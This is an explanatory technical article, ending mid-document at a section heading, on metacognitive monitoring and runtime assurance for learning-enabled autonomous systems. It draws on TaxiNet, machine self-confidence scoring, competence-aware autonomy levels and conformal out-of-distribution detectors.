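# Metacognitive monitoring for assured learning-enabled autonomous systems

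## What is metacognitive monitoring, and why does a learned controller need it?

In autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots, metacognitive monitoring uses a second layer in the control system to estimate how well the system is perceiving, deciding or learning, and to trigger a response when it is doing so badly. Engineers began using it because some of these machines now depend on components that learn their behaviour from data, and the methods that establish trust in ordinary control software do not work on such components.

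TaxiNet is a small, well-studied example. Boeing developed this experimental system to steer a taxiing aircraft along a runway centreline, as part of a research programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. A neural network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the line) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line). A short handwritten controller turns these estimates into a steering command. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

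In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested an early version of the system in more than 4,000 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, in varied weather and at random times between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Because some runs began as much as 8 metres from the runway centreline, the aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it, and then had to stay there. It did so in 55.2 per cent of the runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. The runs sampled difficult starting positions as often as easy ones, so these figures do not estimate performance on an ordinary day, but they do show that the aircraft often failed to reach the centreline or stay near it.

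Performance depended heavily on lighting. Almost every run succeeded late in the morning, but the aircraft consistently failed to stay on the line early in the morning. On clear afternoons, performance varied widely from hour to hour. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the image shortly after noon and then moves across it. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the variation disappeared. They also re-ran the failing cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates, and every case passed, which showed that the network alone was at fault.

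One way to handle changes in light is to train the network on more varied images, which helped a good deal. The best of the first retrained versions met the requirement in 83 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 per cent. It still went wrong where a second runway crosses the first, and the team had to design further training for that spot. Retraining repairs the failures that somebody has already found, but as *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out, a network trained on a finite set of images is not guaranteed to be accurate across the light, weather and camera faults of real operation. The other approach is to equip the aircraft to detect, while it is taxiing, when the network's estimates are no longer trustworthy, and to slow or stop when that happens.

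### The parts and the loop

The network in TaxiNet is a learning-enabled component, a part of a control system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The metacognitive monitor is the layer that assesses this component. The fallback is a simpler controller or manoeuvre, verified in advance, that takes over when the learned component is not trustworthy. For a taxiing aircraft, braking to a halt is often enough. Runtime assurance is the wider practice of checking an unverified controller in operation and overriding it when necessary. Some runtime assurance involves no metacognition, such as a device that brakes near the runway's edge based only on the aircraft's position, without assessing the network.

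In each cycle, the camera takes an image, and the network and its controller use it to propose a steering command. The monitor then assesses whether the command can be trusted. If it can, the aircraft follows it. Otherwise, the system corrects the command or hands control to the fallback. After the aircraft moves, the cycle repeats with a new image.

The handover has to happen while the aircraft is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) models a version of TaxiNet in which the aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second and leaves the runway when it is 10 metres from the centreline. Its sideways speed is 5 sin θ, where θ is the heading error. At a heading error of 30 degrees, the sideways speed is 2.5 metres per second, so an aircraft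 that starts on the centreline and keeps that heading reaches the edge in four seconds. Detection and braking must together fit within that time.

Chakraborty and colleagues stress that many perception errors do no harm. Their controller steers by the rule u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ), where u is the rate of turn and p and θ are the network's estimates of the two errors. If the network always places the aircraft 2 metres too far to the right, the rule settles the aircraft 2 metres to the left of the line. This breaks Boeing's requirement but poses little danger on such a wide runway. A monitor that stopped the aircraft for every such error would raise many false alarms, which are warnings given when the component is working well enough for its purpose. The opposite mistake is a missed alarm, where the monitor gives no warning although the component is failing.

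The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as daylight taxiing in dry weather. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the component was trained. A system can receive such inputs while inside its operational design domain. For example, a sunny afternoon may produce out-of-distribution images if all the training pictures were taken in the morning. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace deliberately created this situation to test their monitors.

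### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

The DO-178C standard for airborne software requires developers to demonstrate, in Cofer's summary, that the software implements its requirements "and nothing else". The "nothing else" part is the hardest to show, and developers rely mainly on two techniques, tracing and structural coverage. Tracing links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and links every piece of code back to a requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. Code that no test reaches indicates a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

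Tracing requirements to code is the first step to fail for a neural network. In a handwritten program, an engineer can point to the line that steers left when the aircraft is right of the centreline. In a network, that behaviour is spread over many numerical weights set by a training algorithm, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that such a model cannot meet the tracing objectives of DO-178C. The same paper finds this no obstacle at level D, a low level of criticality at which the standard does not apply its objectives for detailed requirements. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute part of the problem to an earlier step, because engineers typically cannot break down the requirements into detailed ones when a task needs a neural network. A network is useful for recognising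 a centreline partly because it is hard to specify what one looks like in every light.

Developers can still trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that this covers single examples and cannot show that the system meets the requirement in general. A study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". A network with fixed weights will ordinarily return the same estimate for the same image, so the 2026 paper goes too far when it takes the phrase to mean that the network's output is itself non-deterministic. But nobody can work out from the requirement what the network will estimate for an untried image.

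Structural coverage fails for a different reason. A branch in an ordinary program either runs or does not. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a neural network, every test exercises almost every neuron, and the behaviour changes with the neurons' output values. The simplest measure, neuron coverage, counts a neuron as covered once any test input pushes its output above a threshold. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought this measure close to 100 per cent, and reports faulty corner cases that remained after full coverage.

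Stricter measures exist, and their scores differ. Usman and colleagues applied a range of measures to a cut-down TaxiNet, which takes images of 8 by 16 pixels, using its standard set of 7,386 test images. Neuron coverage was 68 per cent. A measure that splits each neuron's range into a thousand bands and counts the bands reached gave 44 per cent, and four adaptations of the criterion used for high-integrity software gave between 28 and 47 per cent. If tests left a third of ordinary software unexercised, the engineer would go back to the requirements. That isn't possible here because no requirement attaches to any neuron, so the engineer can't act on the score. Trying to raise it may even do harm. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) found that the finely divided spaces behind such measures are full of adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors)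 and contain very few natural ones.

Running a learned system until the statistics are convincing could be impractical. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for prospective DARPA contractors, cited a RAND Corporation estimate that this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and 6 billion dollars for self-driving cars. Strictly speaking, the count would have to start again each time the network was retrained.

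The collision-avoidance networks studied in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) are an exception, because they compress a finite table of advisories. Engineers can compare such a network with the table at every entry and store the right answer wherever the network gets it wrong. No such table exists for camera images. For learned components in general, EASA's *Concept Paper* accepts that the established methods need "significant adaptations or changes". It proposes a discipline called learning assurance, which focuses on the training data, the learning process and the verification of its results.

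Monitoring leaves the network untraceable but moves part of the burden of proof to components that engineers can trace. In Cofer's account, the network may still contain surprises, but the surrounding architecture keeps them from affecting safety. This works only if the monitor and the fallback are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer's slides list this as a potential problem.

### Where the term comes from

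The term metacognition comes from psychology, where it means monitoring and managing one's own thinking. Engineers have borrowed a model from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) that explains how people judge and direct their own learning. It splits cognitive processes into two levels. The object level performs the task, such as memorising a word. The meta level contains a model of the object level and uses it to control that level.

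Monitoring and control connect the object level and the meta level. In monitoring, information passes from the object level to the meta level and updates the model there. In control, the meta level starts, continues, changes or stops what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens compared the two to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. Control gives the meta level no information, so a system that exercises control needs monitoring as a separate function. Monitoring can also exist without control, which Nelson and Narens likened to a spy who has information about a system but no power over it. In an aircraft, a confidence reading that no person or system acts on would be an example.

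In TaxiNet, the object level is the network and its steering controller, and the meta level is the monitor and the logic that triggers a handover. The meta level's model of the object level can be as simple as a record of the lighting conditions in which the network has been accurate.

Nelson and Narens treated people as imperfect measuring devices of their own minds and set out to chart the distortions. In one experiment, they told students to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. The students later recalled 49 per cent. They had overestimated their learning and stopped studying too soon, so an error in monitoring caused an error in control. A monitor that overrates a neural network can cause control errors in the same way.

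Engineers use the two levels and the two flows, but can leave open whether they involve anything like awareness. The psychologists relied on what people reported about their own minds, whereas an aircraft monitor uses measurable quantities, such as the difference between the current image and the training images, or between the network's position estimate and one derived from GPS.

### What a monitor may assess

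The broadest property a monitor may assess is competence, the ability to carry out a given task to a stated standard in given conditions. For TaxiNet, the question might be whether the system can keep within 1.5 metres of the line on this runway, at seven in the morning, under heavy cloud. An operator can ask this before the aircraft moves, and if the answer is no, a pilot can taxi instead. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) illustrates the idea with a passenger who must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90 per cent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 per cent accurate but has performed the task fewer than 100 times. Neither car is plainly the better choice, and the passenger needs to know both accuracy and experience to compare them.

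Reliability is narrower and concerns whether a single estimate, from a single image, is close enough to the truth. A system that is competent overall still produces some bad estimates. Fremont and colleagues found failures even at favourable hours and on favourable stretches of runway, for instance when the aircraft started at an extreme angle. A reliability check has to finish within the control loop, and the response can be as simple as discarding one estimate and waiting for the next.

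A monitor may also check whether a learning process is going well. TaxiNet's weights stay fixed while it taxis, but DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme included components that keep updating themselves in operation in its definition of learning-enabled components, and noted that current assurance methods assume a deployed system does not learn. For a visual landing system, EASA describes a training check that looks for large oscillations and for overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A component that learned in operation would need a comparable check while operating. If that check failed, freezing the weights or restoring an earlier version would make more sense than braking.

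### From Simplex to artificial metacognition

Engineers were building this kind of monitoring before it was called metacognitive. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, an architecture in which a simple, trusted controller protects the system against failures of a complex one. They were concerned with complicated software in general, and learned components became a prominent concern later.

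DARPA (2017) announced its Assured Autonomy programme on 16 August. The programme aimed for continual assurance, in which engineers would establish safety provisionally at the design stage and the system would keep checking it in operation as conditions changed. Neema, who managed the programme, gave the monitors two main jobs, to enforce hard safety limits and to detect when operating conditions had drifted away from the training data. Their results were to be used in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The briefing gave bidders illustrative targets, which included cutting the computing overhead of monitoring from 50 to 10 per cent over three phases and reducing physical trials to a thousandth of the usual 10,000 to 100,000.

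DARPA announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, which has since ended, in January 2019. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, systems were to hold information about their learned abilities and the conditions in which they had acquired them, so that human operators could decide how much autonomy to grant. The machine would therefore monitor itself, with much of the control left to a person.

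Research on metacognition in AI more broadly has since revived, with workshops in 2023 and 2025. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) reviews them. Most of the progress has been in detecting errors. Shakarian found very little work on control in the psychologists' sense, such as deciding how much effort a problem deserves or whether to continue with it. Even when a monitor detects errors accurately, the corrections that follow can fail to improve overall accuracy.

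A system can also perform well when its error warnings are often wrong. Shakarian describes a language-model system for mathematics problems that reached 88 per cent accuracy overall, although slightly less than half of its error warnings were right. A false alarm in that system does little more than trigger a second attempt by a stronger model, whereas a false alarm on a runway may halt an aircraft.

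## How can a system judge whether it is competent for a task?

A system can judge its competence before a task begins by simulating the task many times and comparing the results with a required standard. Many autonomous systems already have much of what they need to do this, because they use a model of the task to choose their actions.

Such a model is usually a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. Earlier states and actions do not affect these probabilities. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A solver is an algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight.

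*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A state records the positions of the truck and the gang on a road network. The truck loses 100 points for each time step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 on reaching its destination. A supervisor who knows little about the software must decide whether to send the truck or cancel the run. An airport operator deciding whether an aircraft should taxi itself on a dark morning is in much the same position.

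### Five factors

Machine self-confidence is a system's own estimate of its competence. In early versions, experts set the confidence values by hand for each system. Israelsen and colleagues developed Factorized Machine Self-Confidence to compute these values automatically and divided the estimate into five factors.

Outcome assessment measures whether the policy's likely results are good enough. Solver quality compares the policy with the one a better solver would find, since large problems force solvers to approximate. Model quality measures how well the decision process matches the real world. Alignment with the user's intent measures how well the software's representation of the task matches the user's understanding of it. Past experience covers the record of this system, and of others like it, on similar tasks.

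These factors can vary separately. A truck on its first delivery may represent the supervisor's wishes perfectly and still score low on past experience. If the supervisor adds a compulsory stop far from the destination, the truck's outcome assessment falls even though its software has not changed.

### Scoring the likely outcomes

To compute outcome assessment, the system simulates the task repeatedly under its policy and records the total reward z of each run. The evaluator sets a minimum acceptable reward, z*. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average margin above the minimum, with runs below it counted as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, with runs above the minimum counted as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

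OA = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM).

It ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the minimum.

Suppose the truck's software simulates ten deliveries. In six of them, the truck arrives after four steps and earns 1,000 − 400 = 600 points. In the other four, the gang catches it after two steps, for a total of −1,000 − 200 = −1,200. The supervisor sets the minimum at 0, which the truck can meet by arriving within ten steps. The UPM is then 0.6 × 600 = 360 and the LPM is 0.4 × 1,200 = 480, so

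OA = (360 − 480) / (360 + 480) = −0.14.

The truck usually gets through, but the score is slightly negative because the loss from a failure is twice the gain from a success. If the supervisor raises the minimum to 300, the UPM falls to 180, the LPM rises to 600 and the score drops to −0.54.

UPM − LPM always equals the average reward minus the minimum, so the sign of the score depends only on the average, and a positive score can hide a rare large loss. A task with a 99 per cent chance of gaining 100 points and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 scores 0.82 against a minimum of 0. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for moderately positive scores. One of their remedies is to square the margins before averaging, which gives large losses more weight and would lower this task's score to about zero. However, squared margins are hard for a supervisor without technical training to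 interpret.

In 10,000 simulations of one delivery, the score was negative even though the truck followed the best possible policy, so the difficulty lay in the road layout and starting positions. In another test, the score fell to −1 on a road network with plenty of escape routes because the solver had not finished refining the policy. The prediction of failure was correct, but a supervisor who saw only the score might have blamed the roads.

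### Checking the solver

Solver quality is meant to separate these two causes. Israelsen and colleagues compare the system's policy with that of a trusted solver, because the best possible policy, which would be the ideal comparison, is not available. The trusted solver needs more time or computing power than the truck has on board, so engineers run it on a sample of tasks before deployment. They then train a second model to predict the rewards the solver would earn on other tasks, from features such as the number of intersections. For the truck, this model consisted of two neural networks trained on 341 random road networks.

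When a new task arrives, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the resulting rewards with the predicted ones. The score depends on how much the two distributions overlap, which has the higher average, and how large the gap is relative to the range of rewards across the training tasks. It runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means the truck's solver is as good as the trusted one. The method summarises each distribution by its average and spread, which the team concedes is a rough description of deliveries that mostly end in either a large gain or a large loss.

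The researchers tested the score by varying how many steps ahead the solver looked. On a network of 13 intersections, solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine ahead, while those that looked one to three ahead did much worse. On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead and only solvers that looked 22 or 28 ahead matched it, so a solver that was competent on the small network was inadequate on the large one. Looking further ahead did not always help, since a solver that looked one step ahead on the large network scored 0.83, higher than those that looked 4 to 19 ahead. This may be because looking further revealed enough danger to make those solvers loiter, which lost points.

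In the 2025 version of their paper, the team had not fully implemented the other three factors. A statistical test of whether records of real runs look like the model's output could measure model quality, but no such records exist before the first run. The team knew of no way to check alignment, meaning whether a model includes everything the user cares about, and they had only sketched how to use past experience. These gaps matter because outcome assessment and solver quality both assume the model is sound.

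The system can partly check the model once the task is under way. A surprise index measures how well the model explains the events the system observes. When the index shows a very unlikely event, the system can run outcome assessment again from its current state. Israelsen and colleagues cite work that used this approach on mobile robots exploring changing environments.

### An aircraft mission

Few supervisors could say how many reward points a mission should earn. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced rewards with ranked outcomes, such as the number of targets visited, and let the user choose the lowest acceptable rank, a method they call generalized outcome assessment. The calculation is almost the same as with rewards, but it adds one to each margin at or above the minimum, so that a run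 that only just meets the requirement still counts in the system's favour.

They tried it on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft with a wingspan of 2.6 metres, which had 60 seconds to fly within 25 metres of as many of six targets as possible. The learning-enabled component was a neural network that predicted the aircraft's motion, trained on 40,000 one-minute flights with random control inputs. Every second, a planner used the network to compare possible sequences of actions and carried out the first action of the best one. The team simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. The averages were as follows, with standard deviations in brackets.

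| Outcome | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

When the requirement was at least three targets, the score was 1 in calm air and indicated a roughly even chance of success in wind. When it was four targets, the score fell to −1 in calm air and was also very low in wind, although the aircraft occasionally managed four. If the requirement was to finish with at least 40 per cent of the battery, the system would report "very good" confidence in calm air and "very bad" confidence in wind.

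The team calculated these scores from 25 missions and did not test them against further flights. The experiment therefore shows that the score responds sensibly to a known difficulty, but not how accurate it is as a forecast. Speed is another obstacle, because simulating the missions took about 47 seconds on a laptop, nearly as long as the mission itself. Unlike a ground robot, a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop while it reassesses a task.

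### How people use a robot's self-report

A self-assessment is useful to a supervisor only if it leads to better decisions. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises an online study in which 255 paid participants each chose whether to send a truck on each of 40 deliveries. The payment scheme rewarded successful deliveries and penalised captures of the truck heavily and cancellations lightly. Reports of outcome assessment, solver quality or both had a strong positive effect on participants' scores, a smaller positive effect on trust and almost no effect on decision time.

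In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) had 155 online participants guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could switch at any time between steering the robot themselves and letting it drive. Driving into a crater ended the task in failure, and debris could throw the robot off course when it was driving itself. Participants began each task with five bonus points and lost all five for a failure, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for each move they made by hand.

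Before some groups of tasks, the robot reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants, the report came from an outcome assessment based on 100 simulations, and for others the software picked it at random. The researchers also had some robots follow their driving policy throughout and others choose random actions about half the time.

Teams failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none, an effect the researchers classed as moderate. Participants also aborted more tasks, perhaps because they took a low report as a sign that the task was hard. The reports did not significantly increase trust, but better driving increased it substantially.

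Participants steered more when the robot reported low confidence and left more to the robot when it reported high confidence. They tended to do this whether or not the report was accurate. A robot with poor self-assessment could therefore lead its operator to hand over control at the wrong moment. The study did not test whether random reports led to more failures than no reports, so it does not measure the harm.

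### Learning how much autonomy to use

In both studies, a person had to decide how far to rely on the machine. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) made this decision part of the machine's planning. The system has four levels of autonomy. At level 0, a person performs the action. At level 1, the system must ask for approval before acting. At level 2, it acts while a person watches and can override it, and at level 3 it acts alone.

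The planner chooses an action and a level of autonomy together to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost, including the cost of human help. It uses a record of approvals, refusals and overrides to predict how the human authority (the person responsible for supervising it) will respond. A separate table, the autonomy profile, lists the levels permitted for each action in each state.

Basich and colleagues define a system's competence as the level of autonomy that would work best if the system knew exactly how the person would respond. This differs from the ability to do the task because it also depends on the person's opinion of the system. For example, a capable robot with a distrustful supervisor might do best to ask permission every time. Calling this kind of competence the "best level" avoids confusing it with ability.

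To find the best level of autonomy, the system sometimes has to try one it has not used before, and unrestricted experiments could be dangerous. The researchers therefore use gated exploration. The system considers levels next to its current one, favouring those with a lower expected cost, but must get a person's permission before trying any level that the autonomy profile forbids. Designers must also choose the initial profile. A strict profile may prevent the system from ever reaching the best level, while a loose one slows learning and permits more unsafe actions. The researchers recommend strict limits where failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and looser ones elsewhere.

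Their convergence theorem states that, as experience accumulates without end, the system will come to choose the best level in every state. It rests on several assumptions:

- The person nearly always gives the same answer to the same request, and the probabilities of the answers depend only on the current situation and do not change over time.
- The system keeps encountering every combination of state and action, and its estimates of the person's responses converge on the true probabilities.
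- A chain of neighbouring levels connects the initial profile to the best level, and the person is willing to allow every level on it.

The theorem relies largely on the assumption that the estimates converge. Once the system can predict the person's responses correctly, it can calculate the optimal level and only has to reach it through exploration. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes or how many mistakes happen along the way. A new supervisor's responses are also likely to change with experience. Basich and colleagues reply that these responses will eventually settle, provided the system's abilities stay fixed. A component that keeps learning in operation would not meet this condition.

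The team tested the method on a simulated campus delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors. At these obstacles, it could initially only ask for approval or leave the action to a person. When the robot repeated a single delivery, it asked for approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150, it no longer asked; it performed 87.5 per cent of actions alone and left the rest to a person. After about 275 pieces of feedback, it chose the best level of autonomy in almost all the states it could still reach, and in about 90 per cent of states across the whole campus, including places it no longer visited. When the deliveries varied, it chose the best level in close to 100 per cent of states across the campus after 450 episodes and about 375 pieces of feedback.

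In a second task, a self-driving car had to use the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It could ask for permission before pulling out. Once it was in the oncoming lane, stopping to wait for an answer was unsafe, so the designers allowed only supervised driving or human control. The expected cost of the manoeuvre fell as the car learned. For safety, the researchers limited how far the car could generalise, so approval to edge out when an oncoming vehicle was far away did not count as approval at any other distance.

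Even a system that always chooses the best level of autonomy may have to rely heavily on people. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that does not distinguish light doors from heavy ones. A person approves every attempt to open a light door and refuses every attempt to open a heavy one, so the robot's records show an even mixture of approvals and refusals for what it treats as the same door. The paper's improved system treats such apparent randomness as a sign that its model lacks a feature, and searches its unused sensor data for one that explains the answers. It therefore cannot find a feature that its sensors do not record. In a simulated delivery task, it found the missing features and operated more efficiently than the original version.

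### When the model is wrong

A self-assessment based on simulation inherits the errors of the simulation's model. Suppose the truck's model underestimates the gang and predicts that 90 per cent of deliveries will succeed, when the true figure is 60 per cent. With the same rewards as before, outcome assessment gives 0.64, but the correct value is −0.14. Running more simulations would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. Likewise, an assessment of TaxiNet in a simulator without shadows would have missed its uneven performance on clear afternoons.

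Israelsen and colleagues recognise this danger and compare it to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves because they lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. They reply that the factors check one another. Low solver quality casts doubt on a high outcome assessment, and low model quality casts doubt on both. The evaluator also sets the required standard, so the system cannot lower it to improve its score. They concede that this gives only limited protection, because most of the data still come from the system's own version of the task. The protection is weaker still in practice, because model quality, the factor that should expose the truck's error, is one of those not fully implemented.

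They therefore also call for comparing predictions with actual results. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. If the truck predicts a 90 per cent chance each time and succeeds in 60 per cent of deliveries, its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. A correct forecast of 60 per cent would score 0.24. The comparison reveals the truck's overconfidence, but only after enough real deliveries in similar conditions. The score also measures only the accuracy of the forecast, so a truck that always predicts capture and is always captured gets a perfect score of 0.

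Competence-aware systems take corrections from a person, so they depend less on their own model. But the level of autonomy they judge best is only as sound as that person's understanding of the machine. If the supervisor relies on the robot's self-reports, as participants in the grid study tended to do, the human check is much less independent.

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence also assumes that perception works well enough, which Israelsen and colleagues list as a limitation. Perception failed in TaxiNet, so a system like it also needs a detector that checks individual estimates as the aircraft moves.

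## How can a monitor tell that a learned component is failing?

A monitor usually has to judge an estimate without knowing the right answer, so it relies on indirect signs of failure. TaxiNet's aircraft, for example, would not need the camera network if it always had a trustworthy measurement of its position on the runway.

Researchers have built detectors around four signs that a learned component may be failing. The input may be unlike the training data. A second model, trained on the component's past successes and failures, may predict an error. Several models, or several answers from one model, may disagree. The output may violate a constraint that every correct output satisfies, such as consistency with the known geometry of a runway.

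### Measuring how unusual an input is

Inductive conformal anomaly detection turns any measure of strangeness into an alarm with a known limit on false alarms. Engineers first set aside a calibration set of ordinary images that they do not use to train the detector. They also choose a nonconformity score, which is higher the less an image resembles the training data. A common choice uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder tends to rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as the score. The engineers then compute and store the score of every calibration image.

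In operation, the detector scores each new image in the same way and computes a p-value:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration images. A small p-value means that few ordinary images are as strange as the new one.

Suppose 19 calibration images have scores of 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 20. A new image scores 17.5. Three calibration scores are at least as large, so p = 4/20 = 0.2, which is unremarkable. The next image scores 25, higher than every calibration image, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If the engineers set the alarm threshold at 0.05, the detector gives a warning.

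The formula adds one to the top and bottom because the new image counts as a member of the group. If all 20 images come from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so an ordinary image triggers this alarm at most one time in 20. The size of the calibration set also limits how strict the threshold can be. With 19 calibration images, no p-value can fall below 0.05, and a threshold of 0.01 requires at least 99.

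The guarantee covers only false alarms, and it holds for any nonconformity score, even a useless one. A detector that scored images at random would wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary images and miss about 95 per cent of unusual ones.

### Adding up evidence over successive frames

At a threshold of 0.05, a camera that takes 20 images a second would cause about one false alarm per second. Engineers can reduce this by combining the p-values of successive frames in a running product, a kind of martingale. One version multiplies the product by 0.5/√p for each frame. If p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for ordinary images, this factor averages 1 and the product does not tend to grow.

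For example, four frames with p-values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.65 give a product of 0.27. If all four p-values are 0.05 instead, each frame contributes a factor of about 2.24, and the product is 25. If the p-values are independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 25 on ordinary images is at most 1 in 25.

These calculations assume exchangeability, meaning the calibration images and the new images would be equally probable in any order. Driving and flying break this assumption. Frames taken a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so one odd object can cause a long run of small p-values, and each is multiplied into the product as if it were new evidence. Conditions also change in one direction, as when the runway grows larger in the image during a landing or the light fades during a flight. The calculated limit on false alarms then no longer holds, so engineers have to measure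 the false alarm rate in realistic tests.

### An early test on emergency braking

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) tried two ways around this problem. In their simulation, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead. A neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and a learned controller brakes to stop 1 to 3 metres short of it. The training images included only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. Heavier rain changed the images but not the car's grip on the road. In one run with heavier rain, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres and the cars collided.

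Their reconstruction method uses an autoencoder to produce several slightly different reconstructions of each frame and computes a p-value for each, so it does not need successive frames to be exchangeable. However, all the reconstructions come from one image, so anything unusual in that image can affect them all. In one ordinary run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the evidence of a problem rose until the car had passed the sign.

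Their distance method uses a network that maps training images close to a single point, and scores each new image by its distance from that point. The method combines p-values from a short window of successive frames. The researchers assume the frames within a window are exchangeable, but acknowledge that the p-values may not be independent.

The team simulated 200 runs, 92 of which included heavier rain than in the training images. Both methods detected the rain in all 92. In the other 108 runs, they gave between zero and two false alarms, depending on the settings. With ten p-values per decision, the settings that gave no false alarms took 18 to 19 frames on average to detect the rain, or just under a second. A car at 95 km/h covers about 25 metres in that time.

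These error rates may be optimistic, because the researchers searched for settings that kept the delay short and do not mention using separate runs for the search. They also stopped each simulation at the alarm, so they did not test whether the warning came early enough to prevent a crash. The reconstruction method took 37 milliseconds per frame with ten rebuilt versions and 75 with twenty, which is longer than the 50 milliseconds between the braking system's frames. The distance method took about 2 milliseconds.

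A 2021 follow-up by Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, included in Vanderbilt University's list of assurance monitors, checks the network's input and output together. A detector that examines only the input cannot take account of what the network does with it.

### Why an unfamiliar input is not a wrong output

Cai and Koutsoukos counted an alarm as correct if the rain was heavier than in training, whether or not the distance estimate was wrong. In another experiment, they painted lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69.

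In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should be judged by how well it finds the component's errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct, which differs from the set of familiar inputs. A model may generalise correctly to an unfamiliar input, so a detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs can discard a correct output. Such a detector will also miss errors on familiar inputs, like those TaxiNet sometimes made at favourable hours.

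Brightening a set of test photographs lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded about four correct answers for every error.

They then tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. They could simulate one because they already knew which images came from outside the original dataset. Across 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs, the perfect detector often missed errors on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the network had never learned, every answer about them was wrong, but the detector still typically missed more than 7 per cent of all errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

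Monitors often use all the training images as examples of safe inputs, including those that the network misclassifies. The researchers also found that removing the misclassified images raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were right.

### Training a second model to predict errors

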